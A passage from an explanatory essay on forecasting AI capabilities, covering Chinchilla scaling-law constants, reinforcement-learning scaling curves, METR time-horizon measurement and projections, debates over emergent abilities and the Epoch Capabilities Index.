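Small corrections to the constants greatly change the projected date. With the original constants, reaching a loss of 1.84 takes 25 times Chinchilla's compute, or two years of growth at fivefold a year. With the corrected ones, it takes tens of thousands of times Chinchilla's compute, or more than six years of growth, because 1.84 is very close to the corrected floor. Even that date is uncertain, since the corrected floor has a standard error of 0.03. The advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it after perturbing the original analysis in several ways.

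### What has to stay fixed

The formula relates loss to model size and the amount of training data for one way of building models. If that method changes, all five constants can change too. A forecaster therefore has to assume that the architecture family, the distribution of the training data and the quality of the tuning stay the same. This assumption is a version of the same-kind premise that researchers can test.

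Poor tuning has already misled AI developers once. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws for language models. They concluded that a company with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. However, they had used the same schedule for the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step, in both short and long training runs. This made training on less data look worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run and got a different law. By then developers had trained several very large models on only about 300 billion tokens each, including DeepMind's own Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and did better on nearly every test.

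The condition about data is getting harder to meet. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models that saw less than one pass of the training text, but developers who run short of good text have to repeat some of it or use worse text. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports that under these conditions, a standard power law fitted to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters and extended to 7 billion predicted lower losses than the larger models achieved. An alternative that accounts for quality and repetition stayed accurate.

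The meaning of *N* depends on the architecture. The Chinchilla models are dense, so they use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so 6*ND* overstates the compute if *N* counts them all, and the constants fitted to dense models no longer apply. The general form of the law may still fit, but testing this requires training a new series of models.

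When a team keeps everything fixed, its forecasts can be very accurate. Marin, an open-source project, trained a series of models with a single recipe, including *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. It published a forecast in advance for the largest model in the series, which has 25 billion parameters and took 10^23 FLOP to train. The forecast used runs with 300 times less compute and came within 0.2% of the final loss, an error of 0.004 on a loss of about 2.

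Such results matter to companies because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the Hoffmann approach as still the basis for applying scaling laws to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mlodozeniec and Frei, who works at Google DeepMind, write in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) that scaling laws shape decisions about architecture and compute in frontier model development. So companies still use the laws, although each fits its own constants to its own training recipe.

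Mlodozeniec and Frei also found that curves can fit the same training runs well and still diverge widely when extrapolated. For each of four published sets of training runs, they fitted the usual formula by the usual procedure, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the compute needed for a given loss differed between the highest and lowest curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Part of the spread arose because the usual procedure often stops short of the best fit. But on artificial data, two curves whose errors were both within 1% of the minimum still differed 75-fold.

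This is Goodman's problem again, here with curves that all belong to the same accepted family. Marin's forecast extrapolated about as far and was right, so the ambiguity doesn't always lead to a wrong forecast. But one success is weak evidence that the next team's software will pick the right curve.

Researchers disagree about which family of curves to use. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes the older kind of law, in which doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5% and a 10,000-fold increase halves it. In Hoffmann's formula, the loss cannot fall below 1.69, so Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 can never halve, however large the model. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the two, and in most of its tests the combined formula extrapolated better than Hoffmann's. It cut the error by more than four-fifths in one test of distant extrapolation, but by only about 6% in another. The survey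 *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) covers more than 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that differences in formula, training setup and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that the papers often give too little detail for anyone to repeat the work.

A forecaster can reduce these problems by staying near the data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends holding back some of the larger pilot runs and checking whether the curve predicts them. It also explains that the effect of an error in the exponent grows in proportion to the logarithm of how far the forecast extends beyond the pilot runs. Small models can still be useful for forecasting, since *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found scaling laws even among models with a few million parameters, provided the researchers tuned them rigorously.

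### From loss to abilities

Even if the chain works perfectly and a forecaster knows that a model in two years will have a loss of 1.91, the formula does not show whether the model will be able to fix a bug, let alone finish a month-long project. The loss is an average over all tokens, so a token that decides whether a program works gets the same weight as a predictable comma.

A model's loss is only loosely connected to its benchmark scores, as a comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla shows. With the corrected constants, Gopher's predicted loss is about 2.00, only about 0.03 higher than Chinchilla's. Yet on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, Gopher averaged 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%, though some of the gain may come from other small improvements in Chinchilla's training. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and econometrics, and nobody could have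 predicted which four from the loss.

Marin predicts test scores in two steps. The team first predicts the probability that a model will assign to the correct answers, which changes smoothly with compute. They then convert this probability into a test score using a second curve, fitted to models from outside the series. Below about 10^21 FLOP, scores stay close to chance even while the probabilities improve, which is one way an ability can seem to appear suddenly. The second step also adds its own assumption that the new model is of the same kind as the outside models, in that it turns probabilities into correct answers as they did.

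No established formula converts a model's loss into a time horizon, such as one working month. Plotting past models' horizons against their losses and extending the line may be unreliable, because most of the best models of 2026 owe much of their skill at long tasks to reinforcement learning, which isn't designed to lower the loss.

### Reinforcement learning has its own curves

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time finding out how the results of reinforcement learning depend on compute. They measured the pass rate, the average share of correct attempts on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of training. It followed an S-shaped curve:

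*R* = *R*₀ + (*M* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*s*)

*R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, *M* is the ceiling, *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *s* sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run, *s* was about 1.7. With that value, a model makes about 2% of its total gain by a tenth of *C*_mid and about 98% by ten times *C*_mid. Another tenfold increase in compute would add only about 2% of the total gain.

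That run lasted 100,000 chip-hours, on a model with 8 billion parameters. The team fitted the S-curve to the first half and predicted the second half closely. They also fitted a power law, the type of formula used for pretraining, to the same data. It implied a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the pass rate was levelling off near 0.65, so carrying over the pretraining formula would have led to a large error. Leaving out some of the early data lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the S-curve gave 0.645 either way.

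The 0.65 ceiling also applies only to a fixed model and fixed training data, not to reinforcement learning in general, and it moved when the researchers changed the recipe. In an earlier experiment, they raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 just by calculating the network's final layer with greater numerical precision. Letting the model reason at greater length slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Part of the levelling off also comes from the measure, since a pass rate can't rise above 1, and the same model would start on a new curve if it were given harder problems.

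The progress of frontier models may therefore consist of many such curves, with companies moving to a new recipe, a larger base model or harder problems as each one flattens. Khatri and colleagues can predict the rest of a run from its first half, but not how soon someone will find the next improvement, which the long-term trend depends on. Their results also show that a new method's early gains can mislead, because some methods that led at low compute finished behind.

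Compute for reinforcement learning has also grown unusually fast. Khatri and colleagues report a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so a developer starting from that ratio could increase it about 27-fold before the two were equal. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than total training compute. Some of the rapid progress since late 2024 may be a one-time gain from reinforcement learning compute catching up with pretraining compute, although METR's figures for November 2026 show no slowdown yet.

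The new regime also complicates the compute trend. When Epoch AI fitted its long-run trend, it left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind systems that play the board game Go. Both learned through intensive reinforcement learning, and most of their compute went to simulating games for training data. Including them would have made growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Leaving them out was sensible at the time, but reasoning models now learn in a somewhat similar way. In a typical experiment, Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 chips to generate attempts at problems and the other 16 to update the model. To convert future compute into a loss, a forecaster needs to know how much of it will go to pretraining, but the fivefold trend gives only the total.

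## Projecting the length of tasks AI can complete

A forecaster can extrapolate a measure of ability directly, without converting compute to loss and then loss to ability. The best-known such measure is the time horizon. To predict when it will reach a working month, the forecaster needs its current level, its doubling time and some reason to think the doubling will continue.

### How METR measures a time horizon

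METR first pays people to do the tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the models and work as fast as they can, but are new to the project. Their times therefore resemble those of a new hire or freelancer, and someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner.

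In AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk, the METR researcher David Rein gave examples of the tasks. One is to choose the file most likely to contain a password from a list of file names, which takes a person a few seconds. Another is to write a script of 20 or 30 lines that processes a small table of data, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the longest, repairing a neural network whose internal codes for words have been scrambled, takes a person about eight hours to do decently.

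When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times and leaves out failed attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5, so one slow person affects the result less. If nobody succeeded or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the task's length.

METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them side by side. For the same reason, it does not count a project as a month-long task if the work splits easily into separate day-long jobs. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new problem.

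The models then attempt each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

logit(*p*) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the number of minutes a person needs, and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Each doubling of the task's length lowers the logit by *b*, so in this formula every doubling is an equal step in difficulty. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes.

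At a 50% chance of success, the odds are even and the logit is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes. At 80%, the odds are four to one and the logit is ln 4, or about 1.386. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.386/*b* doublings shorter than the 50% horizon.

According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The first horizon is about 5.5 times the second, or 2.45 doublings, so *b* is 1.386/2.45, or about 0.56, and *a* is about 4.0. With these values, GPT-5 has a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The formula gives 3% for a 167-hour task, but that extrapolates far beyond the length of any task METR gave the model.

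The same formula implies a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time-horizon paper, explained that this is because measuring 99% reliability would take around 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with hardly any faulty ones.

A 50% horizon is an average over tasks of that length, and a model's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A future model with a one-month horizon will probably complete some month-long tasks reliably and always fail at others.

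### Running out of long tasks

METR's original task set, Time Horizon 1.0, had 170 tasks, only 14 of which took eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1, which had 228 tasks, including 31 that long. None took longer than 30 hours.

A test can locate a model's 50% point well only if it has plenty of tasks that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 there were too few. Kwa's METR note gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the old tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

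METR calculates these intervals by drawing random samples from its tasks and attempts, refitting the curve to each sample and recording how much the horizon varies. The upper limit of 66 hours was more than twice the length of the longest task in the set. In May 2026, METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

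The 27-hour figure that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026 comes from a new set of harder tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the new set includes tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and that most of its human times are estimates. Estimates are more practical because timing two people on each of 50 month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours of skilled work, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. The new tasks let METR measure longer horizons, but those horizons are based less on measured human times.

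### When the horizon reaches a month

The horizon would have to double about 2.6 times (log₂(167/27)) to grow from 27 hours to 167 hours, a working month. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 9.5 months, until early September 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 18 months, until June 2028.

METR's original paper addressed almost the same question in March 2025. The best horizon was then around an hour, and the paper extended the slower trend to get an estimate of 2030, which Kwa still defended in January 2026. Twenty months after the paper, the best models were at 27 hours. Doubling every seven months would have taken them only to about seven hours.

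The slower rate is still worth considering because the fast one may be due in large part to one-time growth in compute for reinforcement learning. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted after the January update that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. That had not happened by November, and the projection at the fast rate covers less than a year, so September 2027 is the better central estimate. June 2028 is a reasonable guess if the boost from reinforcement learning ends soon.

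A company that wanted 80% reliability would have to wait longer. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon, and Opus 4.6's was about 10 times shorter. If the ratio for the models of November 2026 is in that range, their 80% horizon would be between about 2.6 and 5 hours, and it would have to double five or six times to reach a month. At the fast rate, this would happen between May and September 2028.

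### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. If all the true horizons are twice the reported ones, each model's point on a logarithmic chart moves up by one doubling and the slope stays the same. The projected date for reaching a given horizon still changes, because the starting level is different.

ErnestScribbler's finding that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction is an error of this type. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the answer by about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one:

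| Horizon in November 2026 | Month reached, doubling every 3.6 months | Month reached, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| 27 hours | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 62 hours | April 2027 | September 2027 |

In comparison, the doubling time varied by less than 10% across the versions of that reanalysis, which shifts the September 2027 date by less than a month. The choice between the fast and slow rates matters much more, and more accurate measurements of how long people take to complete the tasks would not settle which rate to use.

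Some doubts about the level concern the human times. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because someone who gives up after five hours would have needed more than five hours to finish. Kwa replied to this general point in the METR note, saying that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Both may be right about different attempts, and METR would have to check its records to find out how many attempts fit each explanation.

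Most of the other corrections shorten the horizons. METR found a mistake in its curve fitting that had inflated recent 50% horizons by up to about a fifth, and in March 2026 it published an analysis of its modelling choices. It tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. The reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

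Failures on very short tasks can lengthen a model's estimated time horizon. The standard formula predicts almost certain success on tasks that take people a few seconds, but models sometimes fail them. The formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better than its real one.

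A few tasks could also change a model's estimated horizon substantially. When METR removed the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. METR found that nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning optimization tasks, which Opus 4.6 does unusually well. METR suspected that the drop mainly reflected how few long tasks there were.

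Errors in the task lengths also tend to raise the highest horizons. METR calculated that 80% of single human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than they appear, just as the student with the top mark in an exam probably had some luck. To estimate the effect, METR added extra random errors to the lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR put little trust in the exact figure and could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

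These corrections apply to a model near the limit of the old tasks. Researchers tested the best models of November 2026 on longer tasks, which should help with the problem with the curve's shape. But errors in task length may matter more than before if most of the lengths are estimates.

### Errors that do change the slope

Errors in METR's task lengths leave the estimated doubling time unchanged only if they affect short and long tasks by the same factor. Kwa points out that the tasks in the original paper spanned roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If METR's lengths were right for short tasks but twice too long for the longest, the true range would be one doubling smaller, and correcting the error would lengthen the estimated doubling time by only about 8%.

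Recent trends cover a much smaller range. From GPT-5 to the best models of November 2026, the horizon rose about twelvefold, or a little over 3.5 doublings. If the tasks at the upper end were half as long as estimated, the rise would be sixfold and the doubling time nearly 40% longer. Kwa credits Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, with a similar warning that METR could have misjudged the acceleration of 2025 because it had not timed people on most of the longer tasks. The long-run trend is therefore better measured than the recent one, though the recent one is probably more relevant.

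The chart could also understate how fast AI has progressed, because METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need, and the estimated horizons of the best models are too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

Drawing a trend line between single measurements from different sets of tasks is especially risky. A line from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to the 27 hours in November gives a doubling time of about eight months. Starting instead from METR's corrected figure of 7 hours 38 minutes gives about five months. A forecaster should estimate the doubling time from many models tested on the same tasks.

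Cotra's forecasts illustrate how a noisy level can mislead. In January 2026, her median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be above 40 hours. A few weeks later, after the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative, although she knew how wide the interval was and didn't take the number literally. The November figure, though from different tasks, is close to her January median.

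### Exponential growth or an S-curve

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which assumes exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-curve, the shape that Khatri and colleagues found in reinforcement learning, fits at least as well. They fitted one to the horizons of the 15 leading models in METR's data, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they released the paper. The average squared error was 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

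This comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR minimizes the squared error in its logarithm. If a curve overestimates a five-minute horizon by a factor of two, the error is five minutes. If it misses GPT-5's horizon by only 10%, the error is nearly 14 minutes, which counts more than seven times as much after squaring. A curve fitted this way has to match the newest models and can be badly wrong about the old ones. The S-curve also has three adjustable constants, one more than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and call continued exponential growth plausible. They aimed to show that the data did not exclude a plateau.

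Later models are a better test of the S-curve. A curve of this type reaches half its final height at its inflection point. The best horizons around June 2025 were 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. A curve with its inflection point between those values must level off at three to four hours. The paper is dated 9 February 2026. Eleven days later, METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart, and even the lower end of that model's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above this ceiling.

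Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which the horizon depends on the product of two abilities. One comes from basic training and the other from training in reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. They estimated that growth from basic training began to slow in November 2024 and that growth from reasoning would do so in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

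The November results also count against this forecast. METR's seven-month trend would have put the horizon at five or six hours in July 2026, and an S-curve can at most double after its inflection point, so the model allows a maximum of perhaps 11 or 12 hours. The reported 27 hours is well above that, although the low end of its range, 12 hours, is roughly consistent with the model.

The explanation behind the model could be right even though its dates were wrong. If reasoning became the main source of progress just as the gains from basic training were running out, the steady trend depended on a new method arriving in time, and it will end if the next one is late. As Ge and colleagues say, only knowledge of the field can show whether to expect another such method.

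METR's page on time horizons gives a general reason for not fitting S-curves. An exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and METR had seen no sign of growth slowing. Because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. A little algebra shows how serious this is. Suppose the horizon after *t* months is

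*h* = *K* / (1 + (*K*/27 − 1) × 2^(−*t*/3.6))

where *K* is the ceiling in hours. At any moment, growth is slower than on the pure exponential by the fraction *h*/*K*. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, growth at 27 hours has slowed by only 3%, and the horizon reaches 167 hours after 10.3 months instead of 9.5. With a ceiling of 300 hours, growth has slowed by 9% and the wait is about 13 months. With a ceiling of 150 hours, growth has slowed by 18% and the horizon never reaches a working month.

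The estimated doubling time can change by nearly 10% depending on the method of analysis. Nobody could therefore reliably tell the first two cases from an exponential using the November 2026 data, and the third would be hard to spot. METR is right that fitting *K* to such data is close to guessing. But seeing no slowdown is weak evidence against a ceiling a few times higher than the present horizon.

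The curve might also bend upwards. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential. His reasoning is that an AI with fully general intelligence could do a task of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the doubling times would add up to 3.6/0.1, or 36 months, and the horizon would become infinite in November 2029. But it would reach 167 hours after 8.7 months, only about three weeks earlier than if the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months.

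Longer forecasts depend heavily on how much the trend bends upward. Kwa's METR note gives the example of the AI Futures timelines model, in which the first "Automated Coder" arrives anywhere between 2028 and 2050 depending on this assumption alone. There is little data to base the assumption on.

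## Choosing a measure that makes progress look smooth or sudden

The shape of a trend depends partly on what the forecaster plots. METR's time horizons curve steeply upwards on a linear axis but form a nearly straight line on a logarithmic one. Some measures make gradual progress look like a sudden leap, and since 2022 AI researchers have argued about how many of the leaps they see are produced by the measure.

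### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collected dozens of examples. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23 FLOP. Extending the flat part of either curve would not have predicted the rise.

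People could also misjudge why a curve was flat. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the network's design or its training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with the same general design and about eight times the compute.

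These results worried people who study AI safety, because a dangerous ability might arrive in the same way, with no warning from smaller models.

### Scores that hide gradual progress

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If an answer has *L* parts, a model gets each part right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then the whole answer is right with probability *p*^*L*. For an answer with ten steps, three successive models might look like this:

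| Chance of getting a step right | Average steps right out of ten | Log-odds of a step | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 1.39 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 2.94 | 60% |

Progress slows if we count steps, since the first gain is 3 steps and the next is 1.5. It speeds up if we count whole answers, where the gains are 11 and 49 percentage points. In log-odds, the two gains are nearly equal.

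The choice of measure affects the forecast. Suppose a forecaster has seen only the first two models and expects the next gain to equal the last one. Counting steps gives a forecast of 11 out of ten, which is impossible. Counting whole answers gives 21%. Extending the log-odds gives a 94% chance of getting each step right, which implies that 54% of whole answers will be right, close to the 60% in the table. The log-odds work best here only because of the numbers in the example, and a forecaster would need evidence that a measure predicts well before relying on it in a real case.

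Small tests make progress look more sudden. A model that answers 0.1% of questions correctly will score zero on about 90% of 100-question tests, so it seems to lack the ability altogether.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. Under the second rule, a tiny change in a model's probabilities can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

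"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment in which researchers trained small networks of different sizes to reproduce images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

### When the threshold is what matters

Wei's team had already considered part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even while the scores stayed near chance. They thought this finding left much unexplained, because it couldn't be used to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. The computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly objected in Quanta Magazine (2024) that the critique doesn't show how to predict which measures will jump, or when.

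Another reply is that people often care about the threshold itself. Niroula notes Wei's point that exactness matters in arithmetic. Someone who adds 250 to 130 and gets 980 instead of 380 has two of the three digits right, but the answer is useless for paying a bill. Similarly, a program that nearly runs may be worth nothing to the person who ordered it.

This reply is right about what to forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecaster should extrapolate the all-or-nothing score. In the ten-step example, it is better to extrapolate the chance of success per step and then raise it to the tenth power. This conversion magnifies errors in the forecast. A 93% chance of success per step means 48% of whole answers will be right, while a 97% chance means 74% will be. The difference grows with more steps. A smooth measure can therefore make a jump less surprising, but the date of the jump remains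 uncertain.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) took models at intermediate points in their training and tested them on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval. It used two continuous measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth. Like accuracy, both began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. Schaeffer and colleagues had removed jumps from LaMDA's results by switching to the Brier score, but they also said that models might have real emergent abilities.

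The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another kind of discontinuity that remains. When researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without it. The average over many runs may then rise gradually even though each run either succeeds or fails. A company that trains its largest model only once gets one draw from this distribution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the suddenness of emergence contested.

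*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two later studies with less dramatic results on ordinary benchmarks. David Owen found in 2024 that training compute predicts benchmark performance moderately well, and Schaeffer and other colleagues found in 2025 that the predictability depends on the measure.

### The units of the vertical axis

A forecaster who says that progress is speeding up needs a scale on which equal distances mean equal amounts of progress. Temperature has such a scale, because the step from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large as the step from 20 °C to 30 °C, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit. Most AI benchmarks only rank models. A model that scores 60% is probably better than one that scores 40%, but nobody knows whether the step from 40% to 60% is as large as the step from 60% to 80%.

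*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, to show that the same rise in score can have different causes. If a new model solves 60 more of the problems, a chart shows a rise of 20 percentage points, whether the model became much better at mathematics or learned one technique that happens to solve 60 similar problems.

The time horizon doesn't necessarily avoid this difficulty, even though hours are real units, because a task that takes a person twice as long may not be twice as hard. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, says that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could, but that figure is a ratio of human task times, roughly three hours for GPT-5 and about two seconds for GPT-2.

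*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours, with Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about twelve. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Few people would accept this, even allowing for the large error in both measurements.

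Lewis also found that a model's horizon doubles with roughly every six-percentage-point increase in the share of METR's tasks it completes. The same results therefore show a steady rise if we plot the share of tasks and an exponential rise if we plot the horizon. Lewis suggests that this is because the time people need may grow exponentially as tasks become harder for them. Steady gains in a model's ability would then appear as exponential gains in the horizon.

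The ten-step arithmetic offers a related explanation. If a model has the same chance *p* of getting through each step, its 50% horizon is ln 0.5/ln *p* steps. That is about 3 steps at 0.8, 14 at 0.95 and 69 at 0.99. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% makes the horizon about five times longer, so a steady percentage fall in errors produces exponential growth in the horizon. This explanation is too simple, because it implies that the 50% horizon is only 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, while for GPT-5 it was 5.5 times as long.

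"AI ability is growing exponentially" is a claim about the unit chosen to measure ability as well as about AI. This does not make the exponential trend false. If the measured horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it does so whatever the cause, and it passes 167 hours on the same date whichever axis is used to plot it.

### One scale from many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because models go from scoring near the bottom to scoring near the top. MMLU stopped distinguishing the best models once they scored around 90%. Lee points out that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model that answers every question correctly can't score much above 93%. A forecaster who wants a long series of scores has to combine old tests with new ones.

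Ho and colleagues developed a way of doing this, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It borrows from item-response theory, which testing experts developed to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. The formula is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *α* is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

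A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if scores from enough other models link their benchmarks.

The scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary, because shifting or stretching all the capabilities and difficulties together, and adjusting *α* to match, leaves every predicted score unchanged. Ho and colleagues set both using WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On their scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, while Epoch AI's published index puts GPT-5 at 150. Saying that GPT-5 is 66% more capable than GPT-4 is meaningless, because the percentage depends on where the zero is set.

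The capability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues then compared these values with METR's results and found that

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Adding 0.55 to *C* multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, which means the horizon doubles roughly every four months. So a straight line on the ECI and an exponential in the time horizon can describe the same progress.

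The conversion also gives a date for reaching the working month. Going from 27 to 167 hours takes ln(167/27)/3.69, or about 0.49 units, which is just under 11 months of progress at 0.55 units a year. That puts the date in October 2027, with the ends of the confidence interval in August and December. This hardly counts as independent support for the September date from METR's doubling time, because Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion to METR's horizons.

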